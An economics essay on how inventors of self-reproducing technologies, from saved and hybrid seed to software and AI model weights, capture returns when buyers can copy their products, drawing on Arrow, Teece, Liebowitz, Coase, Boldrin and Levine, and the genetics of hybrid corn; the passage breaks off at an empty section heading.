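# Appropriating returns from technologies that can reproduce themselves, from hybrid seeds to model weights

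## Why a product that can be copied by its buyers is hard to sell at a profit

Ordinary users of a self-reproducing product can make more working copies from the one they bought. Seed is the oldest example, software the most familiar, and the trained AI model the newest. The inventor makes one large investment before there is anything to sell, and each sale then gives the buyer the means to supply other customers. Plant breeders, software companies and AI developers have tried many ways around this problem over the past century, with very uneven success.

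Sellers of self-replicating products fear that each customer may become a competitor, "potentially making every first sale the patentee's last", as Lim (2013) puts it in *Self-Replicating Technologies and the Challenge for the Patent and Antitrust Laws*. Lim describes the case of Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who bought soybeans from a local grain elevator (a depot that buys and resells farmers' harvests) and planted them. Most of the beans would have carried a gene, patented by the seed company Monsanto, that lets the plant survive the weedkiller glyphosate, because 93% of American soybean farmers were then using it. Bowman raised eight generations of crop without Monsanto's permission, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court held that every one of them infringed the company's patents.

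A program is even easier to copy. The buyer duplicates a file, and the duplicate runs as well as the original. Using software for its purpose often requires making another copy, as the US government's lawyers pointed out in Bowman's case, in a brief that Lim quotes.

A trained AI model is also a file, which holds the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. If a company publishes that file or a thief takes it, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file takes some storage and a long download.

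### Seeds that breed true, and files of numbers

The soybeans a farmer sells for oil or animal feed are also seeds that will sprout in soil. Soybean plants, like wheat and rice, mostly fertilise themselves, with pollen and egg from the same flower. After breeders have let a line do this for several generations, the two copies of nearly every gene match, so the offspring inherit the same set and grow much like the parent, which breeders call breeding true. One plant bears dozens of beans, so a farmer can sow the next field with a small part of one harvest, called saved seed. The main exception is hybrid seed, which comes from a cross of two inbred parent lines and whose own offspring yield less.

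Current AI models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic in which each connection has a multiplier called a weight. The developer pays to find the values of these weights through training. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) describes how this works for a language model. The developer breaks a vast quantity of text into small units called tokens, has the network predict the next token, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. The developer then trains the model further on particular tasks. The trained model puts a user's text through the same arithmetic, with the weights now fixed, to produce an answer token by token.

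A developer can sell a model without handing over its weights. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the seller's computers, and the customer sends in a question and gets back an answer. Under open weights, the developer publishes the file under a licence for anyone to download and run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards, for instance by training it a little further.

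### Four terms

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that the inventor can collect. Suppose a new crop variety is worth $1 billion to everyone who grows or eats it, and cost $100 million to breed. The breeder profits by collecting more than a tenth of that value. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, writes the condition as S × V > C, where S is the inventor's share, V is the total value and C is the cost of inventing. Open models are an example of a low share in AI. They do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about four per cent of the money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, which takes both figures from a report by Mozilla, a supporter of open models.

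Excludability is how far a seller can keep people who do not pay from using a product. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) treats it as depending on both technology and law. The owner of a program's code can exclude others through a legal ban on copying, or through encryption and copy protection. Excludability also depends on expense. Romer considers a parking space at a shopping centre effectively non-excludable because the owner could guard it, but doing so would cost too much for what the space is worth.

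First-copy cost is the one-time cost of inventing a product or training a model, which the inventor pays before the first unit exists. Romer imagines a firm that puts 10,000 hours of engineering into the design of a computer disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. This helps the firm as it grows, but if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more drive, revenue covers only the wages and the interest on the factory, and the firm loses what it spent on the 10,000 hours of design.

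Lead time is the period in which an inventor sells without competition from copies. Winter notes that while the price P is above the production cost c, the inventor earns a return of (P − c)Δt on each unit of steady output over a lead of length Δt. A firm that earns $5 million a month above its production costs recovers a first-copy cost of $60 million in a year. If copies arrive after six months, it recovers half of that cost.

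A seller can have high excludability but low appropriability, or the reverse. For example, an inventor who cannot stop anyone from copying an invention may still profit from a long head start or from selling something else that the copiers need.

### Arrow: why inventors invest too little

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow treated invention as the production of information. He concluded that a competitive market would not pay for enough of it, in large part because information can be copied.

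Someone who sells a useful piece of information on the open market creates a rival with the first sale, because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost. The owner can instead keep the information and be its only user, but that wastes it from society's point of view, and the owner may not earn much either, since other firms may be better placed to exploit it. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

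Arrow thought the law could solve only part of this problem. Using information productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part", and employees carry what they know from firm to firm. It is also hard for a patent office to define where one idea ends and another begins. If an inventor discovers that a metal resists heat, the discovery benefits everyone who uses the metal for that property, as well as inventors who then test chemically related metals. No workable patent system would make them all pay for it.

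Arrow concluded that private firms underinvest in invention for three reasons. Invention is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. The inventor can collect only part of the invention's value. Use also has increasing returns, because the same method can serve one factory or a thousand. The efficient price for one more user is therefore zero, but an inventor who wants an income must charge something. Underinvestment is worst in basic research because its results serve mainly as an input to other people's research.

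The claim is that there is too little invention compared with an ideal. But once information exists, Arrow observed, the difficulty of owning it is an advantage, because free copying gets it to everyone who can use it. Any measure that helps inventors charge for information therefore leaves some people without something that would have cost nothing to share. Arrow proposed that governments and other bodies outside the profit system pay for much of the research.

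Arrow also asked whether competition or monopoly gives more reason to invent when copying is not a problem. Suppose an industry's customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 40 to 30. Under competition the price is 40 and sales are 60 units, so an inventor who licenses the method for 10 a unit collects 600. A monopolist in the same industry charges 70, sells 30 units and earns 900. With the new method it would charge 65, sell 35 and earn 1,225, a gain of only 325. The monopolist gains less because most of its profit from the new method replaces profit it already earns. Arrow allowed that monopoly might still do better for one reason, which is that a monopolist may be able to appropriate more of the returns from its inventions.

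Winter thinks copying hurts innovators less in practice than the pure theory implies. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued that innovation is hardly conceivable under perfect and "perfectly prompt" competition, but Winter points out that real imitators take time, which lets the innovator profit before they catch up. Many inventions also cost so little relative to their value that the innovator can recover the cost by capturing a tiny share of that value (S × V > C even when S is tiny).

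Self-reproducing products remove much of that comfort. Arrow's buyer had to understand information to reuse it, and an ordinary imitator has to take a product apart and build a factory. But a farmer can replant a soybean without knowing any genetics, and someone can use a downloaded weights file without knowing how the model was trained. The imitator's delay shrinks to one growing season for seed and to hours for a file. When C runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, as it does for a leading AI model, a tiny S is not enough unless V is enormous.

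Sellers of seeds and model weights have an advantage over the sellers of information Arrow described, because their buyers can learn what the product is worth before receiving it. A farmer can judge a variety by looking at a neighbour's field, and a customer can try a hosted model without receiving the weights.

### Teece: who collects when the inventor does not

Arrow explained why inventors lose part of the gains from their inventions. Drawing on business history, Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, asked who gets that part instead. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, describes the case of EMI, a British records and electronics company whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, and General Electric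 began taking orders for its own in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

Teece's explanation has two parts. One is the appropriability regime, meaning how well the technology's nature and the law protect an invention. The regime is tight for the Coca-Cola syrup formula and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for planning problems that anyone can read and apply. The scanner's regime was fairly loose, since competitors could take one apart and copy its essential features.

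Teece calls the other part complementary assets, meaning the manufacturing, distribution, servicing or companion products that customers need to use the invention. Hospitals needed training and maintenance for a machine as complicated as EMI's scanner. EMI could not supply them and was slow to see that this mattered, while its competitors General Electric and Technicare could already supply both. Economists use "complement" more narrowly, for a product that people buy more of when another becomes cheap or free. Cheaper scanners, for example, lead to more servicing contracts. Copying pushes down the price of the invention and so raises demand for its complements.

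Together, the two parts predict who will profit. Under a tight regime the inventor usually collects, even without factories, by licensing. Some firms that license petrochemical processes also supply the catalyst. Chemical analysis does not reveal how to make the physical structure that gives the catalyst its key properties, so a licensee who breaks the contract can lose the supply. Under a loose regime, if entry requires nothing special, imitators compete the profit away, as small firms with lower costs did when Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s. If the regime is loose and the complements are scarce, the owners of the complements profit. Heart pacemakers were easy to imitate, and the market went to whoever had the specialised sales force. Teece argues that, in the extreme case, the owner of a bottleneck could take all the profit.

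Teece's cases come from companies whose fate was already known, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they test it. Winter, who admires the work, concedes that its general conclusion is "it all depends", but values it for showing what the outcome depends on. An inventor with only a good idea and a weak patent has grim prospects, while one who also owns all the distribution channels may not need the patent.

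Azoulay and colleagues apply the framework to AI. They find patents of little use for protecting models, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in a freely available paper. Secret weights and hard-to-teach craft knowledge give the pioneers fairly tight control for now, but Azoulay and colleagues do not expect this to keep newcomers out for good. Even a model with free weights needs expensive chips to run. They expect the lasting advantage to come from complements, above all the computing power to train models and serve them to customers, and they predict a concentrated industry as a result.

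### Duplicating and rebuilding

Bowman duplicated beans, while EMI's rivals rebuilt its scanners, and the difference affects anything a seller might do about copying. Duplicating reproduces the thing itself, such as a seed, a program, or stolen or published model weights. The duplicate is as good as the original and costs next to nothing to make, but the copier must first get hold of an original. Rebuilding recreates a product's abilities from what it does, so an outsider can attempt it without having the original. AI models are usually rebuilt by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

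Rebuilding a model costs more than copying it, and the result may not match the original. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot AI, one of the three, has neither confirmed nor denied that data from such exchanges went into its model K3. The paper also argues that imitation reproduces a model's answers but not its ability to recover from its own mistakes, which long tasks require.

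*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard a model is to copy by dividing the computing a copier needs to obtain an equivalent model by the computing used to train the original. A stolen file scores close to zero, and a score of one means that copying saves no computing. The paper also proposes a scheme for models that many strangers train together, which repeatedly scrambles the pieces that participants hold so that pieces from different moments do not work together. In a simulation with a small model, an attacker who had gathered every piece still needed about 60 per cent of the computing required to train from scratch.

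Preventing buyers from copying a product may not stop them from rebuilding it. Hosted access keeps a model's weights out of customers' hands, but the seller cannot avoid showing what the model does in the millions of answers it provides each day. This is an example of Arrow's point that using information reveals it, at least in part.

Inventors have tried these ways of earning a return:

- seed that does not breed true
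- patents, licences and lawsuits
- copy protection
- selling access while keeping the product
- giving copies away and earning on a complement
- secrecy
- speed, so that a copy is out of date by the time it works

Weeds that evolve resistance to a herbicide can make saved seed obsolete sooner, because farmers who face them need newer seed. Lim counts such weeds among the alternatives to seed patents.

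## What a buyer who can make copies will pay

A farmer who can replant a seed gets more value from it than one who cannot, and should be willing to pay more for it. The breeder's share of that extra value depends mostly on where the copies go.

### One seed, three prices

Suppose a new soybean variety is worth $10 an acre to a farmer each season for five seasons, until something better replaces it. All farmers are alike and value a dollar received next year at 90 cents today. Saving seed (cleaning it and storing it dry) costs $2 an acre. The breeder spent $20 on development for every acre that will grow the variety, say $20 million for a million acres. Multiplying the seed costs the breeder nothing, a simplification Perrin and Fulginiti (2001) also make in *Dynamic Pricing of Genetically Modified Crop Traits*.

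If farmers have to buy new seed every season, the breeder can charge up to $10 each time. In today's money the five payments come to 10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = $40.95, about twice the cost of breeding.

If farmers may replant on their own land but may not pass seed on, the breeder makes one sale per acre. The buyer gets $10 in the first season and $8 in each of the next four, after the cost of saving seed, so they will pay up to 10 + 8 × 3.0951 = $34.76. The breeder still makes a good profit. It collects $6.19 less than it would from yearly sales, which is the cost to farmers of saving seed four times. Copying does not otherwise reduce the breeder's revenue, because farmers pay for their copies in advance.

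If farmers can also sell saved seed to one another, competition drives its price down to the $2 it costs to save. Perrin and Fulginiti note that small grains yield 30 or more seeds for each one planted, so growers on 3% of the land could supply seed for the whole crop a year later. A farmer who waits one season can then plant the variety for $2 a year and gives up only the first season's $10, so nobody will pay the breeder more than $10.

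| What farmers can do with saved seed | Most the breeder can collect per acre | Does it cover a first-copy cost of $20? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, they buy every season | $40.95 over five seasons | Yes |
| Replant it on their own farm | $34.76 in one payment | Yes |
| Sell it to anyone after one harvest | $10.00 in one payment | No |

Under free resale, farmers would keep $24.76 an acre of the variety's value if it were bred. But a breeder who expects free resale will not breed it, so farmers get none of that value.

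A farmer would pay more for the variety if saved seed took longer to reach other farms. With a delay of two seasons, the farmer would pay 10 + 7.20 = $17.20 to have it at once. With a delay of three seasons, the farmer would pay $23.68, which would cover the breeder's cost.

### Indirect appropriability

The $24.76 that farmers pay in advance for seed they will grow themselves is an example of what the economist Stan Liebowitz called indirect appropriability. A seller who cannot charge for copies can sometimes charge more for the original, because the buyer values being able to copy it. In *Copying and Indirect Appropriability* (1985), he applied the idea to academic journals and concluded that unauthorised copying need not hurt the owner of a work and might even help.

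Twenty years later, in *Economists' Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy*, Liebowitz (2005) went back over the argument and what other economists had made of it. In the simplest case, everyone who buys a CD makes one cassette of it for the car, and the record company can add the value of the cassette to the price of the CD. Journals were a harder case because people did most of their photocopying in libraries, which did not charge for admission. But publishers began to charge libraries more than individual subscribers soon after photocopiers became popular there, and the most heavily copied journals had the largest price gaps. Libraries also shifted spending from books to journals, and many new journals appeared. This fits the theory well, but libraries are also less likely than professors to cancel a subscription over price, so publishers would have had a reason to charge them more anyway.

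Liebowitz sets two conditions. The first is that the value of the copy has to reach the person who buys the original, as it does when the buyer is also the one who uses the copy. Besen and Kirby (1989), in *Private Copying, Appropriability, and Optimal Copying Royalties*, likewise found that the effects of private copying depend largely on whether demand for originals reflects the value of the copies. Liebowitz's second condition is that buyers make similar numbers of copies or that the seller can charge them different prices.

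Unequal copying can limit what a seller collects at a single price. Suppose nine scholars and one library each value reading a journal at $10, and copies are worth another $90 to the library's patrons. If the library is willing to pay for its patrons' full benefit, the journal is worth $190 in all. At a price of $10 everyone subscribes, and at $100 only the library does, so the publisher takes in $100 either way. To collect the full $190, it must charge the library $100 and each scholar $10. That is feasible with journals, because a publisher can tell a library from a scholar. It is much harder with seed or software, where a customer who will make a thousand copies looks the same as one who will make none.

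Liebowitz had claimed only that copying could help the owner in particular circumstances. By 2005 he was complaining that theorists found benefits from piracy nearly everywhere.

### Resale, doubt and credit

Buyers pay more for a new car because they can sell it on later, so the carmaker earns something indirectly from every later owner. Copies are different, as Waldman (2013) explains in *What Limits Indirect Appropriability?*, because someone who sells a copy keeps the original and goes on competing.

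Suppose two customers each value a product at $10, and a copy costs $2 to make. If the seller could commit to selling only one unit, the first customer would pay $18, which is $10 for using the product and $8 for the profit on selling the other customer a copy. Without that commitment, the seller also tries to sell to the second customer. The seller and the first customer then undercut each other until the price reaches $2. Expecting this, the first customer pays only $10.

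With a thousand customers, and time for copies of copies to circulate, even the promise is nearly useless. The first buyer can sell one copy at a good price, but the new owner then becomes a rival, and everyone else pays $2. The seller collects at most $18 from people who value the product at $10,000 in total. Waldman adds that a real seller may hold its price without any promise if new customers keep arriving and prefer originals. Holding the price keeps the seller out of the market for copies but doesn't reduce competition among the copiers.

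*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) reaches nearly the same result with a model of bargaining. A seller meets buyers at random moments, and each pair splits the gain from a deal equally. If two buyers each value some information at 1 and cannot resell it, the seller gets a half from each. If they can resell it, the price drops towards zero as soon as one of them owns it, because the seller and the first buyer then compete to sell to the second, who loses almost nothing by waiting for the next meeting. The seller's best strategy is to refuse to deal with one buyer until the other has paid a half, and adding more buyers does not raise its income. The soybean breeder did better because a farmer who waits loses a whole season, whereas the model lets the wait shrink to almost nothing.

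They also found that the seller can get around resale by collecting the money before releasing the product. With ten buyers, the seller offers nine tokens that have no use in themselves, and withholds the information until all nine are sold. The buyer without a token then has to buy the information first, at full price. Token holders can get it afterwards for almost nothing, so each will pay almost as much for a token as for the information. The seller ends up earning about what it would if the law banned resale. Similarly, a novelist can raise the money for a book from readers before writing it.

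Payment in advance is hardest to get when customers doubt the product's quality, a problem that Ali and colleagues set aside. Suppose the soybean variety is good, but farmers who have not grown it think there is only a 50% chance of that and expect it to be worthless otherwise. A breeder who sells every year has to start at $5. The first harvest shows that the variety is good, so the price rises to $10 for the other four seasons and the breeder collects $35.95. A breeder who sells once, to farmers who save seed for themselves, has to ask for the whole sum before anyone has seen a harvest. It gets half of $34.76, or $17.38, and loses money. A cheap trial bag would not help, because farmers could save seed from its harvest and would not need to buy more. The breeder could instead spend a season on demonstration plots and then sell the remaining four seasons' use for $26.56 in today's money.

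Credit matters for the same reason. A farmer who can borrow only at 100% a year values next year's dollar at 50 cents today, and will pay no more than $17.50 for seed that is worth $34.76 to a neighbour who can borrow at a low rate. If the seed is sold yearly, no farmer has to finance more than one season. The breeder could lend the difference, but would then have to collect instalments from people who already have the seed.

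### Coase and the temptation to cut prices

The example treats all farmers as alike, so it leaves out one more problem, which arises when a monopolist sells a lasting good to customers who value it differently. Coase (1972) examined this problem in *Durability and Monopoly*. His example, as VoxEU retells it, is a monopolist who owns all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell only part of it, at a high price, but after that sale would gain by selling more at a lower price, and then more at a lower price still. Buyers who expect this will wait. Coase conjectured that the price would therefore fall immediately to the cost of production, leaving the monopolist no better off than a firm with many competitors.

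Perrin and Fulginiti worked this out for a crop trait, such as resistance to a weedkiller, that lasts five years and that farmers may replant but not resell. The farmer who benefits most gains 1 a year from it, and the other farmers' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a discount rate of 10%, the five years are worth 3.79 to the top farmer. If farmers believed the breeder's promise never to sell the trait again, the breeder would charge 1.89 and sell to half of them. If they don't believe it, the breeder has to charge 0.88 in the first year, then 0.68, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.31 in the following years.

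They put the breeder's revenue from this falling price at 0.51, compare it with 1.89 from yearly fees, and conclude that the breeder earns only about a third of a normal monopolist's income. This overstates the loss, because 1.89 is what one farmer pays in fees over five years, and only half the farmers buy at that fee. The right comparison is with 0.95. The breeder still loses nearly half of its income, which is a large loss given that its customers are obeying the law.

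In later work, Perrin and Fulginiti (2008), in *Pricing and Welfare Impacts of New Crop Traits*, varied the breeder's legal rights, its ability to commit to future prices and its customers' foresight. The conjecture mattered only when the law lets farmers replant, the breeder cannot commit and farmers think ahead, a combination they considered plausible in much of the world. The breeder then collects 11% of the trait's potential benefits, while farmers and consumers get about 85%. If farmers do not think ahead, the breeder can start with a high price and lower it over time, and it collects about 70%. The result therefore depends heavily on foresight, which is an assumption in these models and probably varies a good deal between groups of farmers.

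Renting removes the owner's temptation to cut the price, because a lower rent would apply to every renter. Yearly seed purchases and software subscriptions are rentals in this sense.

### Boldrin and Levine: early copies are scarce

Most of these arguments treat copying as nearly instant once it begins. Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, answer that copying always takes some time, and that the delay is worth money to the inventor. They also argue that patents and copyright do more harm than good.

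In Boldrin and Levine's model, there are no patents or copyrights, and the inventor owns only the first unit. The buyer may use it or copy it, and each unit used for copying becomes β units in the next period. Buyers will pay for everything that descends from the first unit, including copies of copies, and their competition sets the first unit's price, q₀. An inventor will spend C to create the first unit if C ≤ q₀. However fast copying becomes, there is only one unit at the start and some people want it immediately, so q₀ never falls to zero. Boldrin and Levine point to films that recover their costs during their first run in cinemas and books that do so in hardback.

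They also argue that faster copying can raise the inventor's income. To apply their formulas, suppose the inventor has one tonne of a new grain that people can either eat or plant. People value next year's grain at half of this year's, and a tonne sells for 1 when people eat one tonne a year. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%, the first tonne is worth 1.41 when each planted tonne returns two, 2 when it returns three, and 6.3 when it returns 3.9. A higher yield makes it worth planting more and eating less, which makes the first year's grain scarcer, and the larger later harvests bring in more money even at lower prices. If a 1% price cut raises sales by only 0.5%, a higher yield lowers the value of the first tonne, from 4 when a planted tonne returns two to 1.78 when it returns eight, and closer to 1 as the yield rises further.

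The $10 that the soybean breeder gets under free resale is a reward of this kind. It is above zero, as Boldrin and Levine say it must be, but it fails their test because it is less than C, which is 20. They accept that this can happen to inventions worth making, and suggest that entrepreneurs might then take orders in advance or sell lottery tickets. They also expect a monopolist who controls later improvements to have reasons to suppress them, so a patent that pays for one invention may prevent the next.

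### How scarce, and for how long

The economists Klein, Lerner and Murphy replied to Boldrin and Levine in 2002. In Liebowitz's summary, they argue that demand is unlikely to stay so responsive that every price cut raises revenue, that buyers make very different numbers of copies, and that prices fall too steeply for the owner to collect much. Liebowitz finds this convincing for file-sharing, but thinks the deeper fault is Boldrin and Levine's assumption that people sell their copies, so that money flows back up the chain to the inventor. People who share music files charge nothing, and they do not even get a favour in return because the downloaders are strangers.

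Quah (2003) replies in *Digital Goods and the New Economy* by separating two properties that economists had usually treated as one. A good is nonrival if one person's use leaves it just as useful to others, and infinitely expansible if people can make unlimited copies of it instantly and for free. A live opera is nonrival, since hundreds of people can enjoy it together, but nobody can turn one performance into a million. Quah agrees that a nonrival good keeps a positive price as long as copying takes time. The price can stay positive as copying gets faster and faster, provided that people trade only at fixed intervals, because the inventor is always the only seller during the first interval. If people can trade at any moment, the inventor loses that interval and the market fails, as Arrow's argument would predict. Even when copying is slow, some worthwhile inventions go unmade if the first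 copy costs too much to produce.

In *24/7 competitive innovation* (2002), Quah found that letting economic activity speed up with technology restores the traditional view that competitive markets fail. But he also found that markets became efficient again when he let consumers as well as owners make and sell copies, and when he separated nonrivalry from unlimited reproduction.

Waldman disagrees with Boldrin and Levine because they make different assumptions about how much one owner can supply. Waldman assumes that anyone with a copy can serve every remaining customer, so two sellers are enough to push the price down to the cost of copying. Boldrin and Levine assume that each unit yields a limited number of copies per period, so early sellers run out and the price stays up. Seed lies in between, since it is harvested once a year and each seed planted yields 30 or more. Files come very close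 to meeting Waldman's assumption, which makes it hard to recover the cost of training an AI model by selling copies.

Evidence from ordinary goods supports Boldrin and Levine better. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, studied 18 American industries in which patents did little to stop imitators. Three firms made cars in 1895, and more than 200 did by 1910. The number of personal computer makers grew from two in 1975 to more than 430 in 1992. In their model, people keep investing in innovation until its cost equals the value of starting now minus the value of waiting to imitate, the same subtraction that gave the soybean breeder $10. That difference was evidently large enough to start both industries, although Jovanovic and Wang calculate that innovators still invested too little. They also find that if a government slowed imitation, innovators would gain but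 society as a whole would lose. But each imitator in their model can make only a limited amount, as a small car maker could in 1900, and a farmer with a barn full of soybeans is much less limited.

A breeder who cannot slow copying can still earn something if the copies are worse than the original. *Innovation and IPRs for agricultural crop varieties as intermediate goods* (Eaton, 2013) models farmers who choose between the breeder's seed and an inferior copy that anyone can supply at cost. In the model, the breeder sells to the more productive half of farms, at a mark-up equal to half of what the quality difference is worth to the most productive farm. If that farm gets $10 from the original and copies are 20% worse, the mark-up is $1. If copies are just as good, it is zero. Copies of hybrids are clearly worse, but Eaton notes that saved seed of ordinary varieties may also lose some quality,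 because farmers sort and treat it less carefully.

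## Hybrid corn: seed whose offspring yield less

A farmer can save seed from a field of hybrid corn, and most of it will sprout. But the next crop yields so much less that American corn farmers buy new seed every year. Because the plant's genetics make the copies worse than the original, farmers have a reason to buy again even without a patent or contract.

### How breeders make a hybrid

A corn plant carries its male flowers in a tassel at the top and its female flowers on the ears, where each silk must catch a grain of pollen to produce a kernel. The wind mixes pollen from the whole field. Even the best ear has received some of its pollen from poor plants nearby, as the Connecticut Experiment Station pointed out, so farmers who planted only their best ears did not get a field of equally good ones. Breeders call corn pollinated this way open-pollinated. Unlike a soybean plant, an open-pollinated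 corn plant has many gene pairs whose two copies differ.

To make an inbred line, a breeder pollinates a corn plant with its own pollen, grows the seed, and does the same with the offspring for several generations. Suppose the first plant has one copy each of versions A and a of a gene. Among its offspring, a quarter have two copies of A, a quarter have two copies of a, and half still have one of each. Each generation therefore halves the number of genes with two different versions, leaving only one in 64 of them after six generations. The line now breeds true, but its plants are weak and bear little seed.

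Sewall Wright (1922), in *The Effects of Inbreeding and Crossbreeding on Guinea Pigs*, explained why inbreeding usually does harm. Most mutations are harmful because they are random changes to a complicated mechanism. Natural selection soon removes a mutation if one copy is enough to weaken an animal. If only animals with two copies are harmed, the mutation can survive unseen for many generations. Inbreeding makes offspring more likely to inherit two copies.

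Crossing two inbred lines hides the effects of damaged genes again. Suppose one line has two damaged copies of a gene for strong roots, and the other has two damaged copies of a gene for broad leaves. Their offspring all get a working copy of each gene. The offspring are also genetically identical, because every plant within an inbred line has the same genes to pass on.

George Shull, a plant scientist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, reported in 1908 that crosses between weak inbred lines regained vigour at once and often yielded more than the varieties the lines came from. Edward East, who was doing similar experiments in Connecticut, doubted that farmers would ever benefit. The hybrid seed had to grow on a weak inbred plant, so it was scarce, and East thought its cost would cancel the gain in yield (Crow 1998, *90 Years Ago*).

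Donald Jones, a graduate student, solved this in 1918 with the double cross. The breeder crosses line A with line B, crosses line C with line D, and then crosses the two hybrids with each other. The seed for sale therefore grows on a vigorous hybrid plant, which produces plenty of it. Growers plant the two parents in neighbouring rows and pull the tassels off one of them, so that it can receive pollen only from the other. By the 1960s breeders had improved their inbred lines until they yielded as well as the early hybrids. Companies could then grow seed directly on inbred plants, and they went back to single crosses of two lines, which yielded more and were more uniform.

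### The fall in the second generation

In a field of single-cross corn, every plant has one copy of each gene from line A and one from line B. When these plants pollinate one another, each parent passes on its A copy or its B copy with equal chance, so half the time a kernel gets two identical copies from the same line. One season of saving seed therefore halves the share of genes with two different copies. In a cross of four lines, the two copies come from the same line only a quarter of the time.

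Wright showed that vigour falls in proportion to the loss of unlike pairs, and worked out the rule for any number of inbred lines, n:

second-generation yield = hybrid yield − (hybrid yield − average parent yield) / n

If a hybrid yields 10 tonnes a hectare and its parent lines average 4, its advantage over them is 6 tonnes. Seed saved from the hybrid crop loses half of this advantage if the hybrid was bred from two lines, and so yields 7 tonnes. With four lines it loses a quarter and yields 8.5. Yield then stays at the new level if the plants go on mating at random, so a farmer who keeps saving seed from the two-line hybrid gives up the same 3 tonnes a hectare each year.

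Wright derived the rule from theory and compared it with crosses among inbred families of guinea pigs, which agreed with it about as closely as he thought could be expected. The rule is an approximation for corn, since it ignores selection and assumes that the lines are unrelated. It implies that the return to single crosses in the 1960s increased the yield lost by planting saved seed. In the example, going from four lines to two doubles the loss from 1.5 tonnes to 3. Better inbred parents reduce the loss. If the parents yielded 6 tonnes instead of 4, the two-line hybrid would lose only 2.

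*F1/F2 Corn Variety Study* (Wubben, Farnham and McClure, 2002) measured how much yield drops when farmers replant seed saved from hybrid corn. In 2001, the researchers planted three commercial hybrids on an Iowa research farm, using new seed in some plots and saved second-generation seed in others, and repeated each treatment four times. New seed averaged 163 bushels an acre and saved seed 115, a loss of 29%. The best hybrid lost the most, dropping from 191 bushels to 113, while the other two lost about a fifth.

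If these were two-line hybrids, Wright's rule implies that their parents would have yielded about 67 bushels, or 41% of the hybrid yield, which is close to the ratio in the example. But the trial covered one farm in one season, and the plots of saved seed had 11% fewer plants at harvest, which may account for part of the loss.

### Why farmers buy again

In *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* (1986), an attack on the hybrid seed industry, the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the agricultural economist Jean-Pierre Berlan calculated how much the fall in yield is worth to a seed company. If planting saved seed cuts a yield of 40 bushels an acre by a fifth, the farmer loses 8 bushels an acre. In the early years of hybrids, a bushel of seed planted 7 acres, so a farmer lost 56 bushels of grain for each bushel of saved seed planted instead of new seed. A rational farmer would buy new seed at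 any price up to about 56 times the price of grain.

In 1986 seed corn sold for $70 to $80 a bushel and cost about $15 to produce. At $75, and with the yields in Lewontin's example, new seed paid for itself whenever grain sold for more than $1.34 a bushel. The case for buying new seed is stronger at higher yields. The Iowa plots lost 48 bushels an acre, worth $96 with corn at $2 a bushel. Seed at the 1986 price would cost about $11 an acre at the old planting rate, or $32 at three times that density.

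On poor land, saving seed can be cheaper than buying it. A farmer who harvests 15 bushels an acre and loses 29% of that by planting saved seed gives up just over 4 bushels, worth about $9 at the same price, less than the $11 that new seed would cost. Wubben and colleagues note that farmers in many corn-growing parts of the world do save hybrid seed. Because the yield loss is a percentage of the harvest, it protects breeders best where harvests are large.

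Seed companies cannot charge the full value of the yield that farmers would lose by replanting saved seed, because farmers can buy a rival's hybrid. The fall in yield ensures that farmers return to the market each spring and stops them from undercutting the company by selling saved seed, the problem that left the soybean breeder with $10 an acre.

### Keeping the parents secret

A hybrid's offspring yield less than the hybrid, but its inbred parents breed true. Anyone who obtained a few seeds of each parent line could multiply them and produce the same hybrid indefinitely. Companies therefore sell the hybrid seed and keep the parent lines, much as a company that sells hosted access to a program keeps the program.

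A competitor who buys a bag of hybrid seed cannot easily work back to the parents. Inbreeding the hybrid produces new mixtures of the two lines, and guessing takes a great deal of testing. Lewontin points out that just 20 inbred lines can make 190 different single crosses and nearly 15,000 double crosses, and breeders in the 1930s had thousands of lines. As long as nobody outside the company knew a hybrid's parentage, the company had a product that nobody else could sell until a better hybrid appeared, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture*. (USDA is the US Department of Agriculture.)

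Secrecy can fail because companies contract out much of their seed production to farmers and have to give them the parent seed. Companies supervise these growers closely, mainly to keep the seed pure. American companies now also patent their parent lines, which gives them a legal remedy if a line leaks (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023, *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power*).

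### From one acre to nearly all of Iowa

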